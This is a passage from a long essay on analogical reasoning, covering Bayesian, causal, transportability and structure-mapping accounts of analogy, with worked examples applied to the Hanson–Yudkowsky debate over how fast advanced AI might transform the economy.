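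### Where the prior comes from

*Bayesian Analogical Cybernetics* (2019) makes a much stronger claim for reduction, that Bayesian and analogical inference differ only in whether someone explicitly calculates the probabilities. But it defines analogy as any process that draws inferences from representations. By that definition, nearly all reasoning is analogy, so the claim has little bearing on arguments from analogy in the narrower sense.

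A more limited claim about warrant is easier to defend. Once the vet has settled on her five probabilities, Bayes' theorem determines how much the likeness to sheep should affect her forecast. If she then raised the forecast because the two illnesses seem so alike, she would be counting the likeness twice.

However, the theorem doesn't determine whether her probabilities are reasonable. *Gruesome Predictions* points out that a Bayesian's prior already fixes how seeing one case will change her expectations about the next. Suppose she is about to examine two emeralds. If she gives a probability of 0.4 to both being green and 0.1 to only the first being green, then seeing that the first is green will make her 80% sure that the second is too. If she swaps the two figures, which the rules of probability also allow, she will be only 20% sure.

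The vet may have got her 0.2 from records of parasites that pass between sheep and goats, so that other cases justify it. She may have got it from what she knows about the animals' blood. Or she may have just felt that goats are similar to sheep, in which case she used an analogy before she began to calculate. A Bayesian could call that feeling a prior like any other, but calling it a prior doesn't justify it.

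Someone who can't defend a single prior can use a range. Easwaran suggests this for Bartha's theory, and says a conclusion is worth studying if some of the priors in the range are fairly high. If the vet can't settle on a prior between 0.02 and 0.2, her forecast ranges from 15% to 46%. That is vague, but it may be enough to justify trying a cheap drug.

Trying it would also narrow the range. Each goat that recovers multiplies the odds that the parasite is responsible by 9.5. After three recoveries, both the vet and her sceptical colleague would be at least 98% sure of it, although their priors differed by a factor of ten. Hanson and Yudkowsky couldn't run a trial like this in 2008 because nobody had built the kind of machine they were arguing about.

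## Causal accounts of analogy

Before the vet could use Bayes' theorem, she needed a prior probability that the goats and the sheep shared a parasite. Knowledge of causes is an obvious source, since she could ask what produces the fever and whether the drug acts on it. Some philosophers go further and hold that an analogy is only as good as the causal knowledge behind it.

### Hesse's condition

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Hesse required the vertical relations in an analogy to be causal. In the source, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature we want to infer, and we must have no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. The two hatchbacks' shared engine might meet these conditions, but their silver paint would not.

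Hesse also rejected an analogy once someone had shown that the target lacks an essential causal feature of the source. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat with a fluid. The total amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows, but physicists later discovered that heat can turn into work. By Hesse's standard, that discovery made the analogy unacceptable.

An analogy can meet the causal condition and still mislead. Living under water is causally connected with having gills, but whales live under water and breathe air. This is a minor objection, because any inference that falls short of proof can fail. A more serious objection is that the condition seems to exclude some good analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory,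 such as its colour, crooked path and power to melt metal. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he proposed an experiment to find out whether they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction to points.

Franklin's argument may still have been causal in a weaker sense. If lightning and the fluid were the same substance, whatever made one respond to points would make the other respond too, and he didn't need to know what that was. The twelve likenesses were evidence that the two were the same substance. A causal account can cover Franklin's argument if it requires only a reason to suspect a shared cause, which is close to the "bridge" hypothesis that Nappo and Cangiotti used for Galileo.

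### Determination rules

Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), asked what background knowledge would make the conclusion of an analogy certain. Suppose Bob and John both own 1982 Ford Mustangs with the same engine and trim, in equally good condition. If Bob's is worth $3,500, John's is probably worth about the same, but if Bob's is red, we can't infer that John's is red too. The cars are equally similar in both arguments, so the degree of similarity can't explain why the argument about price is better.

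The difference is that we know which features settle a car's price, and we know that they don't settle its colour. Davies and Russell call this kind of knowledge a determination rule:

if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y)

Here F stands for the make, model, engine, trim, condition and year, and G stands for the price. The rule doesn't contain any prices, so we have to look up one car's price, and then the price of the other follows by deduction. Another of their rules is that nationality determines native language, with a few exceptions. A traveller who knows this can meet one person from an unfamiliar country and make a good guess at what the rest of the population speaks.

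Determination rules fit into the Bayesian account. In the earlier calculation about one shared property, a single case added little because "no particular pattern" was the most probable hypothesis. Someone who knows that A determines whether a thing has B assigns that hypothesis zero probability, and might assign 0.5 each to "everything with A has B" and "nothing with A has B". Observing one thing with both A and B then raises the probability that the next thing with A has B from 0.5 to 1. Davies's *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) defines a weaker counterpart, called uniformity, for rules that hold only statistically.

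These rules needn't be causal. Davies and Russell also list the rule that a zip code determines the state, but a house's zip code doesn't cause it to be in that state. So their account reduces good analogies to deduction plus knowledge of which properties determine which others, and only some of that knowledge is about causes.

We also seldom have such a rule when we need one. Researchers test drugs on animals partly because they don't know all the factors that affect how a drug works. A strict rule for Hanson's comparison would be that being a new growth mode determines the size of the speed-up. But the past speed-ups in his own figures differed in size, so he would need a statistical rule instead, and he has only three cases to base it on.

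### Bartha's two questions

Bartha's articulation model (2010) keeps Hesse's emphasis on vertical relations but allows more kinds of them. To evaluate an analogy with it, we identify what connects the shared features with the inferred feature in the source, then check whether anything we know about the target would break that connection. The connection may be a cause, but it may also be a proof, an explanation, a shared function or a statistical correlation, so Franklin's argument fits the model.

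One of Bartha's examples comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube should have the largest volume. Bartha imagines an advocate who presents the argument and a critic who looks for weaknesses. The advocate has to state the proof for rectangles. One proof is that the lengths of two adjacent sides have a fixed sum, and the product of two positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the two numbers are equal.

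The critic then asks whether this works only in two dimensions. It also works in three. A box with sides a, b and c has faces with areas ab, bc and ca. Their sum is fixed, and their product is (abc)², the square of the volume. The product of three positive numbers with a fixed sum is also largest when they are equal, so the box with the largest volume is a cube. Here the critic's question leads to a full proof, but in general Bartha claims only that an analogy that survives such questions makes its conclusion worth investigating.

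Bartha's model still needs a lot of judgement. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* objects that the model relies on ambiguous terms such as "causal", "relevant" and "critical", and that it has no formal method for combining its criteria. He never meant it to be applied mechanically, but two people could both follow it and still disagree about whether AI resembles farming.

### Norton's local facts

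The philosopher John Norton thinks it is a mistake to search for general criteria for good analogies. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he argues that each refinement of the rules introduces new terms that need rules of their own. In his view, a good analogy is justified by a fact about the particular things compared, which he calls the "fact of analogy."

Take Galileo's argument about the Moon again. Besides the wavy line, Galileo saw bright points appear in the dark part, ahead of the advancing sunlight. They grew until the sunlight reached them. In Norton's reconstruction, the fact of analogy is that the dark patches on both the Earth and the Moon are shadows formed by straight rays of sunlight. If so, the bright points must be high ground. Their height also follows. Some lit up when they were more than a twentieth of the Moon's diameter from the edge of the light, which is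 a tenth of its radius r. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance from the Moon's centre to such a peak is

√(r² + (0.1r)²) ≈ 1.005r

The peak therefore rises roughly five miles above the surface, or about 0.5% of the radius. Galileo estimated the highest at four miles. Norton points out that Galileo could just as well have mentioned a person's head turning towards a lantern, since the tip of the nose lights up before the rest. The Earth was a convenient illustration, and the argument depended on how light travels.

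His other examples include the Reynolds analogy, named after the nineteenth-century engineer Osborne Reynolds. A hot gas flowing through a cooler tube loses momentum to the walls through friction, and it also loses heat to them. If both losses happen in the same way, then

f ÷ 8 = St

where f measures friction and St, the Stanton number, measures the transfer of heat. This is useful because friction is much easier to measure. Engineers found out how good the analogy is by experiment. It fails for smooth flow and for turbulent liquids, and it is a fairly poor approximation for turbulent gases. They didn't need a theory of analogy to find this out.

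Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, accepts Norton's account of these two cases. He reads Norton as breaking an analogy into two steps, neither of them analogical. The reasoner first infers a general fact that covers both source and target, then applies it to the target. If every analogy worked this way, the claim about warrant would be true in a broad form that refers to local facts rather than specifically causal ones.

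Bartha thinks researchers often draw an analogy before they know the general fact, in the hope of finding it. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared hydrogen's spectral lines, the particular colours of light it gives off, with the notes of a tuning fork or a vibrating string, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no separate evidence that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, so on Norton's theory they had no justification. They were wrong, but Bartha thinks the idea deserved a test.

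Bartha concedes that when an analogy succeeds, researchers nearly always find a general fact that explains why. The disagreement is therefore about the early stages of research, before anyone has found such a fact. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* draws a related distinction between predictive and conceptual analogies. Hanson used the growth eras to predict a doubling time, so his analogy is predictive, and it is fair to ask what fact about economies supports the figure. If he had offered the analogy only as an idea worth investigating, it would have needed much less support.

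### Moving a result from one population to another

Researchers face a practical version of the same problem when they run an experiment in one place and want to use the result elsewhere. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that the literature on this mostly lists "threats", or ways the transfer could go wrong. People rarely state the assumptions that would justify the transfer, because explicit assumptions invite criticism. Pearl and Bareinboim set out to state these assumptions as "licenses to transport".

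Suppose researchers test a treatment in a city where 70% of the patients are young. It succeeds in 60% of the young and 30% of the old. They want to know how well it would work in a second city, where only 20% of patients are young. They start with a causal diagram and mark the places where the cities differ:

difference between the cities → age → success ← treatment

The mark points only at age. This encodes an assumption that patients of the same age respond equally well in both cities. The researchers can then keep the success rate for each age group and change the weights:

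| | Share young | Share old | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First city | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51% |
| Second city | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36% |

In symbols,

P*(success | do(treatment)) = Σ P(success | do(treatment), age) × P*(age)

The asterisk marks the second city, "do" means that someone intervenes to give the treatment, and the sum is over the age groups. The researchers learned the success rates from a trial in the first city. They need only a count of patients by age from the second city.

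The right calculation depends on the causal diagram as well as the figures. Suppose the trial recorded hair colour instead of age, and that in the first city all the old patients had grey hair and none of the young did. In a third city, 90% of patients have no grey hair. If the researchers reweight by hair colour, they predict 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30%, or 57%. But if the patients there are the same ages as in the first city, and most of the old ones dye their hair, the right answer is the unadjusted 51%. Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes a diagram of this type, in which two populations have the same ages but differ in how some other feature depends on age. The difference in hair colour is superficial here, but we know that only because we know what dye does.

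If a different strain of the disease in the second city changes how patients of a given age respond, the mark points directly at success. The old success rates then no longer apply, and the researchers would need a new trial unless they made further assumptions. By Pearl's general theorem, a result can be transferred if we can use the rules of his causal calculus to rewrite it so that the differences between populations appear only in terms that involve no intervention. This means we must be able to account for the differences by observing the target, without experimenting on it.

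This is much more precise than Mill's rule about counting resemblances. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes the task as deciding whether "commonalities override differences". Two cities could share 99 of 100 properties, and the one difference could still rule out the transfer if it affects how the treatment works. In cases like this the claim about warrant looks strong, because the diagram and the probabilities together justify the conclusion and the general impression that the cities are alike adds nothing.

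However, the researchers have to draw the diagram first. Pearl and Bareinboim say that causal analysis relies on assumptions that nobody can deduce from non-experimental data and that investigators must be prepared to defend on scientific grounds.

### The Lucas critique

Economists have a version of Yudkowsky's warning about changed causes. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised using past statistical relationships to predict the effects of a new policy. People's decisions produce those relationships, and people decide differently when the policy changes.

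The standard example is the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. One explanation is that firms mistook a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own products and hired more workers. A government might see this record and keep inflation high to create jobs. The record is accurate, but the policy changes the behaviour that produced it. Once firms expect high inflation, they stop making the mistake, and the extra jobs disappear.

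Lucas thought such models were well designed for short-term forecasting but could not predict the effects of a different policy. Yudkowsky made the same kind of distinction when he discussed Moore's law. Lucas's warning also applies to Hanson's table. If people's decisions produced the past growth rates, an economy in which machines make most of the decisions may not follow the same pattern.

Lucas and his followers tried to solve the problem by building models from the choices of individuals, which they hoped would be more stable. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that these models are open to the same objection, and adds that economists had to simplify them drastically to get any numbers out of them. The objection should also worry Yudkowsky, who recommended looking one level down, at the causes of a trend. This helps only if those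 causes are stable, and they can change as easily as the trend.

### A diagram for Hanson's comparison

To carry Hanson's growth figures over to an economy run by machines, we would need a diagram of what sets the doubling time. His 2008 article suggests one possible cause, since he argued there that firms could make machine workers faster than parents can raise children:

time needed to produce a worker → doubling time

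AI would change the time needed to produce a worker, so the mark goes on that variable. But that time hardly varied between hunting, farming and industry, while the economy's doubling time fell enormously. Something else must have caused the past speed-ups, so we can't learn from them what happens when workers become quick to produce. Similarly, we can't learn a treatment's success rate in old patients from a trial that included only young ones.

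The past speed-ups might have come from larger populations and easier contact between them:

population and contact → spread of useful ideas → doubling time

These did vary, so they are more promising. To use them, we would have to estimate how quickly ideas spread in each era, work out how the doubling time depends on that speed, and then estimate how quickly ideas would spread among machines. Hanson's table has only the doubling times. Even with the other figures, three speed-ups would be too few to choose between several possible causes.

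The diagram also shows where the two men disagreed. Yudkowsky thought a mind that redesigns itself would change how the whole system responds, which would put a mark on the doubling time itself and rule out any transfer. Hanson thought existing economic concepts covered such a system, so the marks would fall on causes that economists could estimate. In 2013, Yudkowsky planned to build something like this diagram by fitting one model to many growth records, but he never finished it.

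### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses a problem that affects every causal account of analogy, which he calls the extrapolator's circle. Suppose toxicologists know that a chemical causes liver tumours in rats and want to know whether it does so in people. They can rely on the rats only if they have evidence that the chemical works in the same way in both species. But if they have to find out what it does in people to get that evidence, they no longer need the rats.

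Yudkowsky's aircraft argument has the same structure, since the Wright brothers could calculate enough about their machine that they did not need to compare it to a bird. If all good analogies were like that, people would need them only until they had enough causal knowledge to replace them entirely.

Davies and Russell faced a logical form of this problem, which they call the non-redundancy problem. The knowledge that justifies an analogy should not be enough to give the answer without the source. Their determination rules meet this requirement, because someone can know that model and condition determine a car's price without knowing any prices. The two-city trial also meets it, because the researchers predicted a 36% success rate without treating anyone in the second city, and they could not have obtained that figure from that city's age records alone.

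Steel's own answer is a method he calls comparative process tracing. The toxicologists work out the mechanism in rats step by step, then compare people with rats only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. In an invented case, the steps might be:

swallowing → absorption → conversion to a poison in the liver → damage to DNA → tumours

If biologists expect an important difference only in the conversion, they can test that step on human liver cells in a dish. They might also be able to skip testing some earlier steps. If people who swallowed the chemical by accident have the same kind of DNA damage as the rats, those steps have evidently had the same result in both. Biologists can then use the rats to learn how often the damage turns into tumours, which nobody could ethically find out by experimenting on people.

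This is a good answer when the mechanism has few steps and someone knows where to look for differences. It is less convincing when the size of an effect matters, because two species can share a mechanism and still get tumours at very different rates. The toxicologists also need a reason to expect differences at one step and not at the others, which they usually get from earlier comparisons between species.

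All three replies assume that researchers can learn something about the target without already knowing the answer. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott thinks that many difficulties in research on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are questions about how far a finding can be extrapolated. A researcher who has found a mechanism in one model can at least check some of its steps in a second model. Hanson and Yudkowsky had the opposite difficulty, because they knew too little about the target to justify any transfer.

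### Where causal knowledge comes from

Another objection is that even if good analogies depend on causal knowledge, people seem to get that knowledge by generalizing over similar cases, which is what causal knowledge was supposed to explain. In the treatment example, the 60% success rate comes from particular young patients in a trial. To apply it to the next young patient, the researchers have to assume that she resembles the patients in the trial. The biochemist in the hemlock example relied on past cases in the same way.

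According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Cartwright holds that scientists can sometimes generalize from one careful experiment if they control the materials and have secure background knowledge. For instance, a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can expect another pure sample of the same compound to melt at the same temperature, because she knows that a pure compound's composition fixes its melting point. But chemists learned that from a great many earlier samples.

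Randomised experiments reduce the dependence on judgements of similarity but don't remove it. If researchers assign patients to the treatment at random, the treated and untreated groups will tend to be alike, even in ways nobody thought to list, so the researchers can compare them without deciding which features matter. They still have to decide which features matter when they apply the result to someone who wasn't in the trial.

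Norton answers that each inference depends on some local fact, which in turn depends on other local facts, and that no universal principle of similarity has to support them all. That may be how science works, but every stage still involves inferring from cases to further cases, so a determined critic could say that Norton's account still relies on analogy throughout science.

The critic would be overlooking that some comparisons are riskier than others. Young patients are much alike, and researchers can check comparisons between them against hundreds of cases. An economy of farmers differs far more from an economy of machines, and nobody has checked that comparison. A causal model replaces the one large comparison with many smaller ones, which must then be combined correctly. A defender of the reduction can therefore admit that all causal knowledge relies partly on likeness, and still deny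 that the likeness between two distant things adds any further support once the causal model is in place.

Even the short steps depend on more than likeness. Davies and Russell imagine someone who has looked closely at only one red robin, which had legs longer than its beak and a scratch on its beak. She can reasonably expect the next robin to have legs longer than its beak, but not a scratch, although the two birds are equally alike in both cases. To tell the difference, she needs to know that body proportions are much the same throughout a species and that injuries are not. She could have learned this from other kinds of bird, by noticing which features they shared within each species. But she would be assuming that robins are like other birds in this respect, so she would need some judgement of likeness to learn which likenesses matter.

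## Structure-mapping: a computational theory of analogy

To apply a causal account of analogy, someone has to know which similarities matter before making the comparison. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed identifying them from the form of the two descriptions alone. She argued that an analogy carries a system of relations from source to target and leaves most other features behind. She and two computer scientists later turned her rules into a program, so we can trace how the rules apply to a particular comparison.

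### Relations and systems of relations

Gentner argued that an analogy doesn't get stronger with every feature the two things share. In her simplest example, 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4, and also as 200 is to 400. The number 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, but that doesn't make 2 and 4 the better match, because only the relation "twice as great as" counts.

Gentner distinguished attributes, which describe one thing ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which link two or more things ("the planet revolves around the sun"). A higher-order relation links other relations, as in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve". According to Gentner, people interpreting an analogy drop attributes and try to keep relations. They prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference she called systematicity.

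Her main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system. The sun is more massive than a planet, and it is also hotter. Both facts are relations, but people carry over only the one about mass. Gentner explained this with the equations for the two systems:

gravity: G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ R² = m₁ × a₁ = m₂ × a₂

electricity: −q₁ × q₂ ÷ R² = m₁ × a₁ = m₂ × a₂

Here m is mass, a is acceleration, q is electric charge, R is the distance between the two bodies and G is a constant. The bodies pull on each other with equal force, so the lighter one accelerates more and moves more. Mass, distance, force and motion constrain one another in both systems, and temperature appears in neither equation.

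Hesse told people to prefer causal relations. Gentner thought this would rule out too many analogies, and that asking for "appropriate" abstractions would be too vague. Her rule, systematicity, often picks out causes anyway. Suppose someone compares heat escaping from a house with water in a vessel. They know that the vessel has a lid, and that puncturing the vessel causes the water to flow out. The fact about the puncture has other facts nested inside it, so someone following the rule would choose it over the fact about the lid without checking whether either is causal.

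The theory also covers abstraction, which Hanson contrasted with analogy. The analogy "The atom is like the solar system" does not use some facts about the solar system, such as the sun's colour. The abstraction "The atom is a central force system" uses everything in its source, which is only a pattern of relations. Gentner treated the difference as one of degree. By her account, Hanson's "growth mode" is the pattern of relations left when details such as ploughs and steam engines are removed from farming and industry.

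She also conjectured that learners move from close similarities to analogies and then to general laws. One person trying to understand how water flows through a narrowing pipe thought first of a hose, then of trains changing speed and balls hitting walls. He eventually stated the general principle that water speeds up and its pressure drops where the pipe narrows. This was an informal observation of one learner, but if learning usually goes this way, people may need analogies to reach the abstractions that Hanson wanted them to use instead.

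### How the program compares water with heat

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, described the program and took readers through a small example. In the source, water flows from a beaker through a pipe into a vial. In the target, heat flows from hot coffee along a bar into an ice cube. The program receives these descriptions:

| Water | Heat |
|---|---|
| Water flows from the beaker to the vial through the pipe | Heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube through the bar |
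| Pressure is greater in the beaker than in the vial | Temperature is greater in the coffee than in the ice cube |
| The pressure difference causes the flow | – |
| The beaker has a greater diameter than the vial | – |
| The water is liquid and has a flat top | The coffee is liquid and has a flat top |

The program begins with local matches, which pair one item from each side. Relations must be identical, so "flows" can pair only with "flows". Quantities need not be identical, so temperature can pair with pressure or diameter. Objects pair if they occupy the same position in matching statements. This produces 14 pairings, some of which conflict. For example, the coffee pairs with the beaker, because something flows out of both, and also with the water, because both are liquid.

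Next, the program collects the pairings into consistent groups. Each item may have at most one partner, and if two statements are paired, the items in them must be paired too. Pairing the two flows therefore also pairs beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube, water with heat, and pipe with bar.

It then merges groups. The pressure difference and the flow of water both belong to a larger statement, that one causes the other, so their groups join up. The two facts about liquids also go together. Three interpretations remain:

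| Interpretation | Objects paired | Candidate inference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure corresponds to temperature | Beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube, water–heat, pipe–bar | The temperature difference causes the flow of heat | 5.99 |
| Diameter corresponds to temperature | Beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube | None | 3.94 |
| Water corresponds to coffee | Water–coffee | None | 2.44 |

A candidate inference is a statement from the source that is connected to the matched statements but has no counterpart in the target. The program copies it into the target, replacing each source object with the target object it was matched to. It thus infers why the heat flows, which wasn't in the description of the target.

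The score is a sum over all the pairings in an interpretation. The match between the two flows scores 0.79, and each match passes 80% of its score down to the items it contains, so water–heat gets 0.63. Beaker–coffee gets the same 0.63 from the flows, plus 0.57 each from the pressure and diameter matches. The program combines them like this:

1 − (1 − 0.63) × (1 − 0.57) × (1 − 0.57) = 0.93

Objects that take part in many nested relations therefore score highly, which is how the program implements systematicity. The best interpretation gets some of its score from the diameter match, even though it excludes that match.

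Falkenhainer and colleagues also tried letting any relation or attribute pair with any other. The program then made 74 pairings and 26 interpretations. Four interpretations tied for the top score, and two of those matched temperature with diameter. So the program succeeded partly because someone had already used the word "flow" for both water and heat. Gentner required identical relations because, if they only had to be similar, we would need to explain what makes them similar, and then what makes the parts of that explanation similar, without end.

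### What the score leaves out

Falkenhainer and colleagues called each candidate inference "only a surmise", which other methods have to test. They also wrote that the weights have nothing to do with probabilities about the source or target. An early version adjusted the interpretations' scores to sum to 1, but they dropped this adjustment partly because it prevented comparisons between different sources.

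The best interpretation of Rutherford's analogy scored 6.03. It led to the inference that the difference in mass and the mutual attraction cause the electron to revolve around the nucleus, but physicists gave up the idea of planet-like orbits in the 1920s. The true inference about heat scored 5.99, under slightly different matching rules, so the scores did not distinguish the true inference from the false one.

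A productive analogy can also score low. PHINEAS, a larger program that used the matcher, had no theory of heat when it was given measurements of a hot horseshoe cooling in water. It retrieved a case in which water had drained from a beaker into a vial and copied over its theory of that case, producing a new theory in which heat flows along a path at a rate that depends on the temperature difference. The match scored only 2.675 because the program had almost nothing to match on the heat side and copied nearly everything.

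The water theory needed a pipe, so PHINEAS posited an equivalent for heat and then identified physical contact as a likely one. Falkenhainer and colleagues compared this with physicists who assumed that light needs a medium because other waves do, and proposed the ether, which turned out not to exist.

PHINEAS is a good example for those who think analogy contributes something to discovery that Bayes' theorem doesn't. The program proposed a new hypothesis without assigning it a probability. A Bayesian could still reply that the program only recombined concepts it already had.

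### The two AI comparisons as lists of relations

We can set out the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky in the same way. The following lists are an illustration, and neither man wrote his comparison in this form. For Hanson's comparison with earlier growth, the lists might be:

| | Move from farming to industry | Arrival of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Industry overtakes farming as the main source of output | AI overtakes human labour as the main source of output |
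| Matched | Rival producers learn from the innovators | Rival developers learn from the leading developer |
| Inferred | The change in the main source makes the economy double much faster | The same happens with AI |
| Inferred | Learning by rivals keeps the innovators' lead small | The leading developer's lead stays small |

For the comparison with human evolution, they might be:

| | Evolution of human brains | Development of advanced AI |
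|---|---|---|
| Matched | Natural selection improves brains | Developers improve AI systems |
| Matched | Human brains can do more than chimpanzee brains | Advanced AI can do more than earlier AI |
| Matched | The improvement causes the difference in ability | The improvement causes the difference in ability |
| Inferred | The difference in ability lets humans pull far ahead quickly | Advanced AI pulls far ahead quickly |

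We can line up these relations without a theory of how advanced AI works. Under structure-mapping, then, a likeness can be more than superficial even when the reasoner doesn't understand the target's mechanism. This helps Hanson answer the charge that his comparison was like an alchemist's. Lemons and gold share an attribute, yellowness, whereas economic eras and AI, at least as described here, share relations.

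The theory also partly supports Hanson's claim that depth depends on the question. Diameter was a distraction in the comparison of water with heat. But suppose the target is a ball bearing and a marble of equal mass, which need different amounts of heat to warm by one degree. Falkenhainer and colleagues say that diameter would then enter the mapping, because the diameter of a container affects how much it can hold.

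Of the two AI comparisons, the one with evolution would score higher, because its matched relations form a causal chain. But Hanson could easily add a chain of his own by writing that industry overtook farming because machines could do more work than muscles, then writing something parallel about AI and minds. Each extra pair of identical relations would add at least half a point to his comparison's score, but adding a line to a description is no reason to change a forecast about AI.

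The size of the speed-up is another problem. The program has a setting that copies constants from the source into the target unchanged. If Hanson's description included a 140-fold speed-up in growth because industry overtook farming, the program could infer a 140-fold speed-up from AI, but the structure doesn't determine whether that number should stay the same.

Yudkowsky's analogy is hard to map because he expected AI to redesign itself. AI would have to correspond both to natural selection, which does the improving, and to the brains it improves, and the one-to-one rule forbids this. We can get around the rule by describing an older AI that improves a newer one. But the newer AI then improves its own successor, and human brains did nothing comparable while they were evolving. The feature that was supposed to make takeoff accelerate therefore has no counterpart in the source. Yudkowsky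 based his case for acceleration on this difference, using a causal argument about feedback that structure-mapping can neither supply nor check.

### Purpose, meaning and hand-built descriptions

The psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard agreed with Gentner that structure matters, but their multiconstraint theory gives more weight to two other preferences, for matching things with similar meanings and for matching whatever is important to one's purpose. None of these preferences is absolute, and people look for the mapping that best satisfies them overall. Holyoak and Thagard's program, ACME, represents every possible pairing as a node in a network. Compatible pairings strengthen each other and incompatible ones weaken each other until the network settles.

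Gentner's theory considers purpose separately, when judging the result. Holyoak and Thagard's version lets purpose influence the mapping itself. This fits the AI dispute better in one respect, because two people with different purposes could choose different mappings without either making a mistake. Someone who wants to know how fast the economy will grow has reason to focus on output, while someone worried about who will be in control has reason to focus on power.

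In 1992, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, with David Chalmers and Robert French, made a criticism that applies to both programs. They argued that the people who write the descriptions do most of the hard work, by choosing which few facts out of thousands to include and wording the two sides to match (recounted in Turney 2008, *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine*).

Hofstadter later illustrated the point with ACME's comparison of the 1991 Gulf War with the events before the Second World War. In a simplified version, the program is given the facts that Saddam is president of Iraq and Iraq invades Kuwait, and that Hitler is Führer of Germany and Germany occupies Austria. It pairs Iraq with Germany largely because each country appears in both facts about its own war. But the number 2 also appears in both "5 is greater than 2" and "2 is twice 1", so by the same method Iraq would correspond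 to 2 and Saddam to 5. Adding information about which words have similar meanings doesn't solve the problem. If the program is also given that presidents are like conductors, and invading is like marching onto something, it can match the invasion of Kuwait with an orchestra walking on stage.

He also had doubts about higher-order relations. At a demonstration of the Structure-Mapping Engine, he noticed that it had found two situations analogous mainly because each description joined two parts with the word "and". He thought "cause" was nearly as uninformative, because almost every event involves causes.

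This is a strong objection to treating the programs as models of how people understand situations, but a weaker one to the matching rules, which might work well on descriptions written for another purpose. Falkenhainer and colleagues tested this with descriptions that other programs had generated. In the comparison of water and heat, the matcher produced fewer spurious interpretations with one program's more complex descriptions than with many handmade ones. But the matcher is still sensitive to how its input is worded. It treats "the block is red" differently from "the colour of the block is red", although the two are logically equivalent.

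Turney also describes later systems that built their own descriptions from sketches or text, but these still relied on large stores of hand-coded knowledge, in one case more than 58,000 concepts. His own program takes only two lists of words as input, such as "sun, planet, gravity" and "nucleus, electron, electromagnetism". It searches a huge collection of text for phrases in which two of the words occur close together, and uses the patterns it finds to measure how similar one pair's relation is to another's. With seven words in each list, there are 5,040 ways to match them, and the program picks the one whose relations are most similar overall.

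On twenty problems, half from science and half from common metaphors, it agreed with the intended answers 91.5% of the time. Turney's colleagues averaged 87.6%, not a statistically significant difference. The best alternative method he tried, which also used hand-coded labels for parts of speech, reached 76.8%.

This shows that people don't have to write out the relations by hand. But somebody still chose the words, and every word in one list had a partner in the other. Anyone who compares AI with the Industrial Revolution has to decide whether coal, patents and private servers belong on the lists. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about what to include.

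### Probabilistic mapping

Newer programs represent concepts and relations as lists of numbers learned from text. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2025 review of this work, relates it to the processes psychologists have proposed and calls structure-mapping perhaps the best-known theory of analogical reasoning. One of the newer programs is explicitly Bayesian. Lu, Ichien and Holyoak (2022), in *Probabilistic Analogical Mapping With Semantic Relation Networks*, treat the choice of a mapping as a problem of inference:

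P(mapping given the two descriptions) ∝ P(the two descriptions given the mapping) × P(mapping)

Holyoak and colleagues illustrate the preparation with the solar system and the atom. The main concepts come from the text, and each gets a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word. Another program supplies a list of numbers for the relation between each pair of concepts. The result is a network for each side of the analogy, with concepts as points and relations as links (Linford, Ichien and colleagues, 2022, *Impact of semantic representations on analogical mapping*).

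*Zero-shot visual reasoning through probabilistic analogical mapping* (2022) applies the method to images. The likelihood depends on how similar the matched concepts are and how similar the matched relations are, with a weight that balances the two. The prior favours one-to-one mappings but does not require them. Relations no longer have to be identical, so the program can match "invades" with "occupies".

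This approach combines analogy with Bayesian inference and doesn't reduce one to the other. The program uses Bayes' theorem to calculate probabilities, but its preference for one-to-one matches and its attention to relations come from theories of analogy. The probabilities apply to the mapping, not to conclusions drawn from it. If the program gives a probability of 0.9 to the mapping that pairs the sun with the nucleus, that isn't a 0.9 probability that electrons orbit like planets. Someone could be certain that AI developers correspond to factory owners and still have no idea whether a developer's rivals will catch up.

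*Bayesian Analogical Cybernetics* suggests that systematicity could itself result from Bayesian model selection, which compares whole hypotheses by how well they predict the evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a source and a target share three relations, and each match had a 50% chance of occurring by coincidence. If one mechanism, with a prior probability of 10%, would produce all three relations and the feature we want to infer, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5³, or 8, which raises the mechanism's probability to 47%. If the relations are unconnected and the mechanism accounts for only one of them, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises only to 18%. A Bayesian therefore has good reason to prefer connected matches.

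The calculation also addresses Hofstadter's complaint about "cause", because it depends on how common each relation is. For example, "rivals learn from the innovators" was true of factories and may be true of AI developers, but it is also true of other businesses, such as bakeries. If each of the three matches had a 90% chance of occurring by coincidence, together they would raise the probability only from 10% to 13%. The Structure-Mapping Engine scores a match the same whether the relation is rare or found almost everywhere.

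## Precision against scope

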